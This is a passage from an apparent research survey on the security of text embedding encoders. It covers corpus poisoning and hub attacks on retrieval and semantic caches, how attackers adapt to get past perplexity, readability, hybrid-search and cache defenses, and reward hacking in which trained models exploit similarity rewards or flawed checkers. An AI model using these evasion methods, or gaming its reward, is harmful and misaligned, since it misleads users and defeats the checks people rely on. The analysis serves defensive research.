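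### Anisotropy in numbers

In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed direction is distributed like one of the vector's coordinates. The squares of the 768 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/768. Random cosines therefore average 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√768, about 0.036, and roughly 95% fall between −0.07 and 0.07.

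Some encoders give unrelated texts a cosine similarity far from 0. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured an average of 0.685 on E5, which is 19 standard deviations above 0. On all-mpnet-base-v2, the average was 0.001.

A simple model shows when this crowding helps an attacker. Suppose every embedding contains the same amount of one shared direction m:

u = √b · m + √(1 − b) · r

Here r has length 1, is at right angles to m, and carries whatever is specific to the text. If the specific parts of two texts have a cosine of ρ, the texts score

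s = b + (1 − b)ρ

Unrelated texts have a ρ of about 0, so b is the encoder's baseline. A higher b squeezes all scores into a narrower range but leaves the ranking of ordinary texts unchanged.

An attacker gains something if a text's embedding can consist of m alone. Such a text scores √b with every query, and it outranks any honest passage for which

ρ < √b / (1 + √b)

With a baseline of 0.7, the text scores 0.84 everywhere and outscores passages with a ρ below 0.46. Lowering the baseline to 0.02 reduces its score to 0.14, so it outscores only passages with a ρ below 0.12.

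Even a score of 0.84 may not rank first in a large text collection. For a query about parents bringing a baby home, the best genuine passages in MS MARCO scored about 0.86 on E5. This fits Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that a single crafted passage reached the top ten for roughly 0% of general queries on most encoders.

### Hubs

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others. Hubs occur naturally in high-dimensional data because a point near the middle of a collection is a little closer than usual to everything else. A search engine returns an item whose embedding is a hub for many unrelated queries. Attackers want to make hubs because a single item can then reach many users. GASLITE targets the average of a set of query embeddings, which is a natural place for a hub.

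In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary images into hubs. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then used gradients to make small changes to an image's pixels that moved its embedding toward that average. They added the image to a collection of 5,000 and searched with 25,000 captions. With ImageBind, an encoder for images, text and sound, the crafted image ranked first for about 21,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

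The attack works so well because ImageBind places images and text in separate regions. Two random texts have an average cosine of 0.219, but a random image and a random text average only 0.014. Even a caption and its correct image have an average cosine of 0.311. The center of the captions has an average cosine of 0.454 with them, close to the √0.219 ≈ 0.47 expected from the geometry. The crafted image had a lower average, 0.392, but still outscored most of the correct images.

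A crafted hub on ImageBind ranked first for only 5.5% of queries when the queries were also images, although it ranked in the top ten of a 200-image collection for 88% of them. An encoder that places images and captions closer together should therefore be harder to attack with a universal hub.

Hubs for a single topic are harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and made hubs for individual clusters, which ranked first for every caption in their cluster. They then tried a correction that lowers an item's score if it is close to too many typical queries. This cut the universal hub's share of first places from 85.1% to 0%, but the topic hubs' share only from 100% to 95.3%. A topic hub is close to few typical queries, so the correction has little effect on it. A better encoder can't easily prevent topic hubs either, because a useful search engine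 needs queries about mortgages to lie close together, and there will always be a point in the middle of them.

The opposite of a hub is a text that relevant queries tend not to retrieve. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for such texts among Wikipedia subjects. They used one subject (such as Romanesque architecture) as the query and ranked a related one (such as a particular church) against 799 subjects with no direct link to the query. The encoder Contriever placed the related subject in the top 50 about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The researchers could partly predict a subject's success rate from its embedding, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 depending on the encoder. A text's position therefore affects how easily people find it even when nobody is attacking the system.

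### Why dot products are weaker

The attacks on Contriever showed that a longer embedding raises a passage's dot product with every query for which its cosine is positive. If the query embedding has length 1, a passage embedding of length 4 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and outranks one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9.

This is a serious weakness only if some text makes the encoder produce a very long vector. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests with single known queries, GASLITE raised the score of an unrelated statement on the two Contriever models about three times as much as pasting in the query did. The ratio was about 1.7 on the other two dot-product encoders, not far above the 1.4 to 1.6 on the five that use cosine similarity. So Contriever's extreme vulnerability is not typical of encoders that use dot products, and Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know why its vectors can grow so long.

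The fairest comparison is between multi-qa-mpnet, which uses dot products, and all-mpnet-base-v2, which uses cosines, because both started from the same pretrained model. With ten passages on a topic, GASLITE reached the top ten for 56% of unseen queries on multi-qa-mpnet and 27% on all-mpnet-base-v2. The models' later training also differed, so the scoring formula may not account for the whole gap. Switching to cosines still looks like the easiest improvement, as long as the developer trains the encoder for them.

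### When a cosine is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to learn a vector for every user and every item, such as a film. The dot product of a user's vector and a film's vector predicts how much the user will like the film. Many systems then use the cosine between two films' vectors to measure how similar the films are.

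The trouble is that different sets of vectors can make identical predictions. Multiply the first coordinate of every film vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user vector by 3, and no dot product changes. In this invented example, one user and two films give the same predictions in all three rows:

| User vector | Film vectors | Predicted scores | Cosine between the films |
|---|---|---|---|
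| (2, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the objective. Let X be the table of which users chose which items, B the matrix of item vectors, and XA the matrix of user vectors. One common objective is to minimize

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

One common objective for training embeddings depends on the learned matrices A and B only through their product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, leaves that product unchanged but can change the cosine similarities, so the objective doesn't determine them. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Another common objective penalizes the sizes of XA and B separately,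 where X is the training data. This fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique, though they aren't necessarily the best measure of similarity.

Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but their proof covers only linear models. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the freedom to stretch dimensions arbitrarily disappears if training itself scales the vectors to length 1, as contrastive training on cosines does. Scaling them afterwards doesn't help, because the stretching has already changed their directions.

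Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because rescaling coordinates can change the cosine between two vectors even when both keep length 1. For example, the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1 but have a cosine of 0.5. With many varied items, though, no such rescaling would keep every vector at length 1, so the proof's conclusion should hold for realistic collections.

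The objection is therefore weak for most of the encoders in this debate. InfoNCE computes its loss from the cosines, so stretching a dimension would change the loss. An encoder that uses the same weights for queries and documents also avoids the problem, because it can't stretch a dimension for queries while shrinking it for documents. The objection is stronger when a developer trains separate query and document encoders on dot products, then uses cosines to compare documents with each other.

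Bouhsine goes further and writes that the cosines of encoders trained this way reflect genuine relationships of meaning. The proof doesn't support that claim, because it shows only that training determines the cosine. Training can still produce cosines that reflect meaning poorly, as it does in the encoders whose scores barely change when a sentence is negated.

### Are crowded spaces easier to attack?

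Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that anisotropic encoders are easier to attack, because a few passages can cover queries that lie in a narrow range of directions. Their figures for eight cosine encoders allow a rough check:

| Encoder | Average cosine of a query and an unrelated statement | Unseen topic queries reached with 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 70% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 45% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 0.373 | 53% |
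| Stella | 0.196 | 20% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 79% |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.132 | 43% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 38% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.001 | 27% |

The rank correlation is 0.52, which could easily be chance with eight encoders. Arctic is the easiest to attack despite its low baseline, and Stella is the hardest even though its baseline is higher than that of four of the other encoders. The baseline is also only a stand-in for the average cosine between random texts.

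Li and colleagues measured anisotropy more directly, by averaging the cosines of 100,000 random pairs of documents from each collection. On MS MARCO, this average correlated at 0.91 with the success of corpus poisoning. They left out Contriever because it uses the dot product, so the correlation is based on seven encoders, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99. Attacks succeeded for 6% to 10% of queries on three of the encoders and for less than 1% on the other four, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between these two groups. It is also one of 36 correlations in that part of the study, and the only strong one for poisoning that they report.

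They also tested IsoScore, which measures how evenly embeddings use the available dimensions. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, encoders with higher IsoScores tended to suffer more successful attacks (correlations of 0.65 and 0.62), the opposite of what we would expect if an even spread protected them, though neither result was statistically significant. "Isotropic" can mean different things, so an encoder that looks safer by one measure may look worse by another.

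### Encoder size

Comparing encoders from one family removes some of the differences other than size. In the Qwen3 family, poisoning succeeded less often against larger encoders on both MS MARCO and HotpotQA, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion-parameter encoder was slightly less vulnerable than the largest. Misspelled queries also affected the larger encoders less. On Natural Questions, they lowered the quality of results by 17.4% for the smallest encoder and 10.1% for the largest.

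The Qwen3 family has only three sizes, and the pattern doesn't extend to other encoders. Linq has 7 billion parameters, but attacks on it succeeded for 44% of HotpotQA queries, compared with 25% for the smallest Qwen3 encoder. The larger Qwen3 encoders might also do better partly because the attack's search works less well on larger networks.

GTE, the encoder on which Li and colleagues' attack never succeeded, also has 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain its resistance. According to NovaSearch's model card, *stella en 400M v5*, the developers built the Stella encoders from two GTE models, one of which is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the resistant encoder. Still, GASLITE reached the top ten for every known query on Stella. Its success rate for unseen topic queries was lower on Stella than on any other encoder in the table, so Stella may have inherited some resistance, but the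 different tasks and search methods make this hard to judge.

### Changing the geometry on purpose

Correlations can't show whether spreading out an encoder's embeddings would make it safer. Li and colleagues tried spreading them out in the smallest Qwen3 encoder. They fine-tuned it on MS MARCO with a penalty for high cosines between documents, and compared it with a version trained without the penalty. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while search quality stayed at 35.5 out of 100.

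They then misspelled, reordered and reworded the queries. Among the seven encoders, those with a higher average cosine had tended to lose more from several of these changes, with a correlation of 0.97 for synonym swaps on MS MARCO. But retraining the encoder to remove the crowding did not make it consistently less sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues also let each token in the encoder draw on the words after it as well as before it, as GTE does, and again found no consistent benefit.

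Neither experiment included a new poisoning attack, where lowering the baseline seems most likely to have an effect. In the simple model of a shared direction, a lower baseline does not change the ranking of ordinary texts, as happened on FiQA, but it removes much of a universal hub's advantage. At a baseline of 0.801, a text made only of the shared direction outranks honest passages with a ρ below 0.47. At 0.139, that limit falls to 0.27. Attacks on general queries should therefore become harder.

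A better embedding space probably would not stop attacks on a known query. MiniLM and all-mpnet-base-v2 already give unrelated texts cosines near 0, yet text crafted with GASLITE still ranked first for every known query on both. The attacker needs only a text that lands close to one query, where the encoder is supposed to put a good answer, and can do this without a crowded space or a hub.

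## Do defenses hold against an optimizer that knows them?

Since a safer embedding space probably won't stop an attacker who knows the query, developers need other defenses. They can filter suspicious text, combine the similarity score with other evidence, or train the encoder on attacks. Any of these may stop existing attacks but fail once an attacker learns how the defense works. The useful test is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense.

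### Why the attacker has to adapt

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) protected a question-answering system with a screen for new documents, a re-ranking step that favors trusted sources, and a vote among three language models from different companies. The system searched a collection of 2.7 million passages, to which the attacker added five documents supporting a false answer for each of 100 questions. The defense cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

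The researchers then left the exact question out of the poisoned documents and gave each one a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested passed the screen. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% when the system had no defense.

The adapted attack is weaker than the original on an undefended system, so the defense did hinder the attacker somewhat. But an attacker will use whichever version works best, so the defense effectively lowered the success rate from 79% to 62%, not to 1%. The vote added little because all three language models read the same poisoned passages and made the same mistake. Mohanty and colleagues think RobustRAG has a sounder design. It generates an answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one bad passage can't affect how the model reads the others.

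Surviving one adaptive attack is only weak evidence that a defense is safe. The developers of one defense against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data tested it against changes to the attack's loss function and to its learning rate, but not against both at once. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that combining the two changes exposed a weakness the developers had missed.

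### Fluency and vector length

Token search usually produces gibberish, which a language model finds hard to predict. Perplexity measures this. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

A text's perplexity is 50 if the language model gives every token a probability of 1/50. A filter can set its limit at the highest perplexity in a collection of genuine passages and reject any text above it, so it rejects none of the passages in that collection. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this filter caught the ordinary GASLITE passages on E5.

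They then tried three ways around the filter: adding a perplexity term to the search objective, shortening the trigger from 100 tokens to 10, and considering only tokens that GPT-2 rated among the most likely 1%. With each change, the attack kept most of its success after filtering.

The perplexity filter can also fail against attackers who don't know about it. Mohanty and colleagues cite results for poisoned documents written by a language model, which perplexity detected with an AUC of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO. AUC is the chance that the filter scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUCs were lower than that because the poisoned documents were usually more predictable than the genuine ones.

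Low perplexity doesn't make a text readable, since a passage that keeps repeating a brand name can be easy to predict. A language model asked to rate readability can catch such text. But Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Adversarial Decoding*, showed that an attacker can optimize for readability as well as similarity. A readability filter caught 81.8% of the poisoned documents from an older method but none of theirs, and a perplexity filter caught 13.3% of theirs. On one recent encoder, documents from each method reached the top ten for 41% of queries, so optimizing for readability didn't make the attack less successful. On Contriever, it lowered the rate from 67% to 61%.

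A limit on vector length was harder to get around. On Contriever-MS, which ranks by dot product, Ben-Tov and Sharif rejected every passage whose embedding was longer than that of any genuine passage. This removed the ordinary GASLITE passages, which had reached the top ten for 99.9% of unseen topic queries. When they added a length penalty to the search, the passages that survived the filter reached the top ten for only 9.6% of those queries. They expect that a better search could raise this figure.

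The difference probably comes from what each attack depends on. Gibberish is only a by-product of token search, so an attacker can avoid it with little loss of effectiveness. The attack on Contriever-MS depends on long vectors, so limiting vector length removes most of its advantage. That limit doesn't help encoders that rank by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

### Adding keyword search

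Many search engines combine embeddings with BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this hybrid search also stops poisoning. The combined score is

score = α·v + (1 − α)·b

where v is the embedding score and b the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. With α at 0.5, a crafted document with v = 1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.6 and loses to an honest one with v = 0.8 and b = 0.7, which scores 0.75.

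The attack used pairs of documents, one harmless-looking and one with malicious instructions. Both had to appear in the top five results for a target query. To stay hidden, the documents also had to appear for fewer than 30% of ordinary queries. Thornton ran 50 attacks optimized only for embedding similarity on about 68,000 posts from a computer security forum. Pure embedding search returned both documents in 38% of attacks, and hybrid search in none, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Adding keywords to the documents in 25 configurations didn't help the attacker either.

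An attack that optimized for both scores together did much better:

| Attack and search method | Both documents in the top five | Both in the top five and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack on embedding search | 38% | 6% |
| Embedding attack on hybrid search | 0% | 0% |
| Joint attack on hybrid search, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Joint attack on hybrid search, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Joint attack on hybrid search, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

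Thornton concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks considerably harder, comparing the 38% for embedding search with the joint attack's 20% to 44%, but these figures measure different things. On either measure in the table, the joint attack on hybrid search did better than the embedding attack on embedding search. The joint attack was also tested under easier conditions, on a sample of only 2,000 documents, where fewer documents compete for the top five. Without a run of the joint attack on embedding search in the same sample, the results don't show how much hybrid search still protects against an attacker who knows about BM25.

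Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the joint attack stayed hidden more often as the weight on keywords increased. An attacker who knows the query can easily copy its words, which also raises embedding similarity. Hybrid search might help more against attacks on a whole topic, where the attacker has to guess the wording, but the experiment didn't test this. Thornton also didn't measure the effect on search quality. Many companies already use hybrid search because it improves results, so any loss in quality may be small.

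### Checking parts of a stored question

A semantic cache stores the text of each old question, called the key, along with its embedding, so it can use evidence that the similarity score leaves out. *Similarity Is Not Validity* describes a defense that embeds parts of the key separately.

Suppose an attacker sends the question "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" and the cache stores it with the false answer 1945. A user later asks, "What is the death date of Samuel Blackwell?" The two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.974. If the cache deletes "1945?" from the stored question, the similarity rises to 0.996. This rise is suspicious because shortening an honest rewording usually lowers the similarity.

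The defense calls the largest such rise the Deletion Gain. For a new question q and a key k,

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where E is the encoder and the maximum runs over shortened versions s of the key. To make these versions, the cache splits the key into segments and keeps each unbroken run of them. Four segments give nine shortened versions, and a finer split into two-word segments gives more. The split doesn't have to find the attacker's addition exactly. If removing that addition would raise the cosine by γ, and a shortened version's embedding (scaled to length 1) lies within a distance ε of the resulting text's, the gain is at least γ − ε.

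Deleting a harmless phrase such as "Please tell me" also raises the similarity, so the defense rejects a match only if the deleted text also seems to have influenced the stored answer. It checks whether the answer repeats any deleted words that aren't in the new question, or whether the deletion makes the key noticeably less similar to the answer.

The researchers compared this defense with others on three kinds of poisoned entry, using a small E5 encoder. Each defense could reject about 5% of valid matches. The table shows the share of poisoned entries blocked:

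| Defense | Short, fluent questions | Questions with an added false answer | Optimized collisions | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cosine threshold | 24% | 37% | 96% | None |
| Agreement among three encoders | 31% | 36% | 99% | 21 ms |
| Perplexity | 5% | 2% | 43% | 79 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain and answer check | 82% | 96% | 98% | 0.02 ms |

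The new defense is fast because the cache computes the extra embeddings when it stores an entry. They take 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry. With other encoders, the defense blocked 71% to 80% of the short, fluent questions.

The researchers then attacked their own defense:

| Attack | Success without the defense | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the added text into the question | 0% | 0% |
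| Repeating the added text in several places | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Search with the rules, thresholds and gain scores | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| Gradient search with the user's exact question | 58.7% | 8.7% |

An attacker can make the added text harder to isolate, but the text then usually stops controlling the answer. For 67% of its targets, the search attack found at least one entry that matched the question and passed the defense, but few of those entries carried the false answer. As with vector length on Contriever-MS, the attacker has to give up something the attack needs to evade the check.

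These tests were fairly light. The search refined 12 candidates over two rounds for each target, and the gradient attack had only 48 targets, so a more persistent attacker may do better. The defense also assumes that the key contains everything the attacker wrote. If a cache uses only the last message of a conversation as its key, the attacker can put the harmful text in an earlier message.

The defense also doesn't reliably catch wrong matches in general. The researchers replayed real prompts from three collections at a cosine threshold of 0.90. On the collection of search queries, only 14.2% of matches were valid. The defense rejected 5.0% of the valid matches but only 3.5% of all matches, which implies that it rejected only about 3% of the wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 35% for a collection of chatbot prompts. The defense detects planted text that steers an answer, and ordinary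 wrong matches often don't contain any.

### Training the encoder on attacks

Adversarial training shows a model attacks while it learns. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied it to CLIP's text encoder. For each caption S, they looked for a version S′ with one changed character that moved the embedding as far as possible. They then adjusted the encoder f to reduce

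‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder. The altered caption should end up with the embedding that the original caption had before.

To find S′, the method tests a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that does the most damage, and tries 50 random characters there. This takes only two batches of encoder runs, so it is fast enough to repeat throughout training.

The researchers tested one version of CLIP on sorting news stories into categories. Hardening raised its accuracy under a stronger one-character attack from 44.7% to 60.1%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 74.4% to 73.9%. Accuracy at recognizing images fell from 76.4% to 73.4%, because CLIP recognizes images by comparing them with short texts. A bigger version of CLIP with both encoders hardened lost more accuracy on unaltered inputs. It ranked the right image first for 56.0% of unaltered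 captions, down from 60.6%, and for 48.7% of captions in which an attacker had changed two characters, up from 37.5%.

This training mainly prevents evasion. It teaches the encoder that an edited text means the same as the original, which is true of a typo but not of a changed fact. When the researchers allowed any one-character edit during training, including ones that turned one word into another, accuracy on images dropped to 65.5%. Excluding edits that created new English words gave much better results. They also left out attacks that replace whole tokens, because those often change the meaning. Training an encoder to ignore such replacements might make it score "withhold" and "administer" as even more similar than it does now.

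In one experiment that bears on collisions, the researchers used gradients to search for texts whose embeddings matched those of 100 captions. The search reached an average cosine of 0.89 and recovered 34.4% of the captions' words with the ordinary encoder, compared with 0.95 and 46.4% with the hardened one. Optimization therefore raised the score further on the hardened encoder, but the resulting texts also shared more words with the captions. That would be useful in a reward, although the recovered words were mostly in the wrong order.

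The evidence for search encoders is thinner. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) generated poisoned documents quickly enough to train on them. Its preliminary results show fewer successful attacks and no loss of search quality. In *RAGuard* (2026), adversarial training lowered attack success from 10.1% to 7.2% when poisoned documents made up 10% of the collection. Each condition had between 33 and 190 queries open to attack, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

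### Proofs against small edits

Certification replaces testing with a proof that no edit up to a given size can change a model's answer. Within that limit, the proof would hold even against an attacker who knows the defense. A common method is randomized smoothing. As *CluCERT* (2025) describes it for text, the system makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a small edit can't change it.

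The random changes also destroy information. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), replacing tokens at random throughout a prompt lowered a classifier's accuracy from 100% to 75.7% at a replacement rate of 10%, and to 3.8% at a rate of 50%. Replacing tokens only in text added at the end kept accuracy at 88.8% at a rate of 50%, but the proof then covers only attacks on that text.

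Another method limits how far each edit can move a classifier's output. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) applied it to news stories. They proved that the classifier's answer was correct and would stay the same after any single-character edit for 38.8% of stories, and after any two edits for 13.9%. They tested small classifiers rather than encoders that produce similarity scores. Certification of cosine similarity is further along for images, where changes can be arbitrarily small. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies which caption has the highest cosine similarity to an image when an attacker can alter the pixels slightly.

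Even a strong certificate for text would do little to prevent corpus poisoning. In GASLITE, the attacker chooses 100 tokens freely, and a proof that covers changes to two characters doesn't apply to a passage written from scratch.

### Safeguards for a training reward

Four common safeguards have had very different amounts of testing on similarity rewards:

| Safeguard | Evidence from similarity rewards | Main weakness |
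|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | A stronger penalty didn't solve the problem in Xu and colleagues' synthetic-data runs | Limits how far the model moves, not where |
| Early stopping | Most successful runs were short, but none compared stopping points using human ratings | Needs a separate measure of quality |
| Several metrics together | Adding BERTScore to BLEURT prevented collapse in translation | Fails where the metrics share an error |
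| Independent final check | GPT-5.2 preferred the supervised model's Tibetan translations to those of the similarity-trained one | Stops being independent once developers select on it |

Developers also add rules against particular failures, such as the script check that Zhang and colleagues used in their Tibetan runs.

A drift penalty could be more selective. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method for image generators that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty, because reward hacking often happens where uncertainty is high. With a similarity reward, disagreement among several encoders might measure this uncertainty, but it would miss mistakes they all make.

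*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows why it matters when training stops. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for similarity to human critiques. When the reward measured only recall, or how much of the human critique was covered, the model wrote far too many points. A reward that also counted precision failed later in training, when the model began repeating the same critique. The researchers could see the problem because a separate reward for outcomes fell while the similarity reward rose. They then told the language model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first. Because a language model judged the similarity, this is only indirect evidence about cosine similarity between embeddings.

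Whether a combination of metrics helps depends on which errors it removes. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a precise definition of a hackable reward. Let J(π) be the average reward of a model π and J*(π) its true quality. The reward is hackable if there are two possible models with

J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

so that the worse model gets the higher reward. Adeola's test supplies an example. A model that wrote only the false copies would average 0.99, and one that wrote only the faithful rewrites would average 0.83. Adding a second encoder's score with equal weight would fix this pair only if that encoder preferred the rewrites by more than 0.16. In the cache experiment, requiring three encoders to agree blocked hardly more of the fluent attacks than a higher threshold on one, so combining encoders may not add much.

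An independent check is necessary because the reward can rise as the outputs get worse. Moya and colleagues used GRPO to train a model against a flawed pass-or-fail checker. Over 20 rounds, the share of outputs the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the starting model's outputs already exploited the flaw, so most runs would probably deteriorate more slowly. Although this reward wasn't a similarity score, a cosine score that stays high when facts are altered could hide a decline in the same way.

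The check also has to stay out of training and selection. Human ratings of fresh outputs, collected after the developer has chosen a version, would meet this condition.
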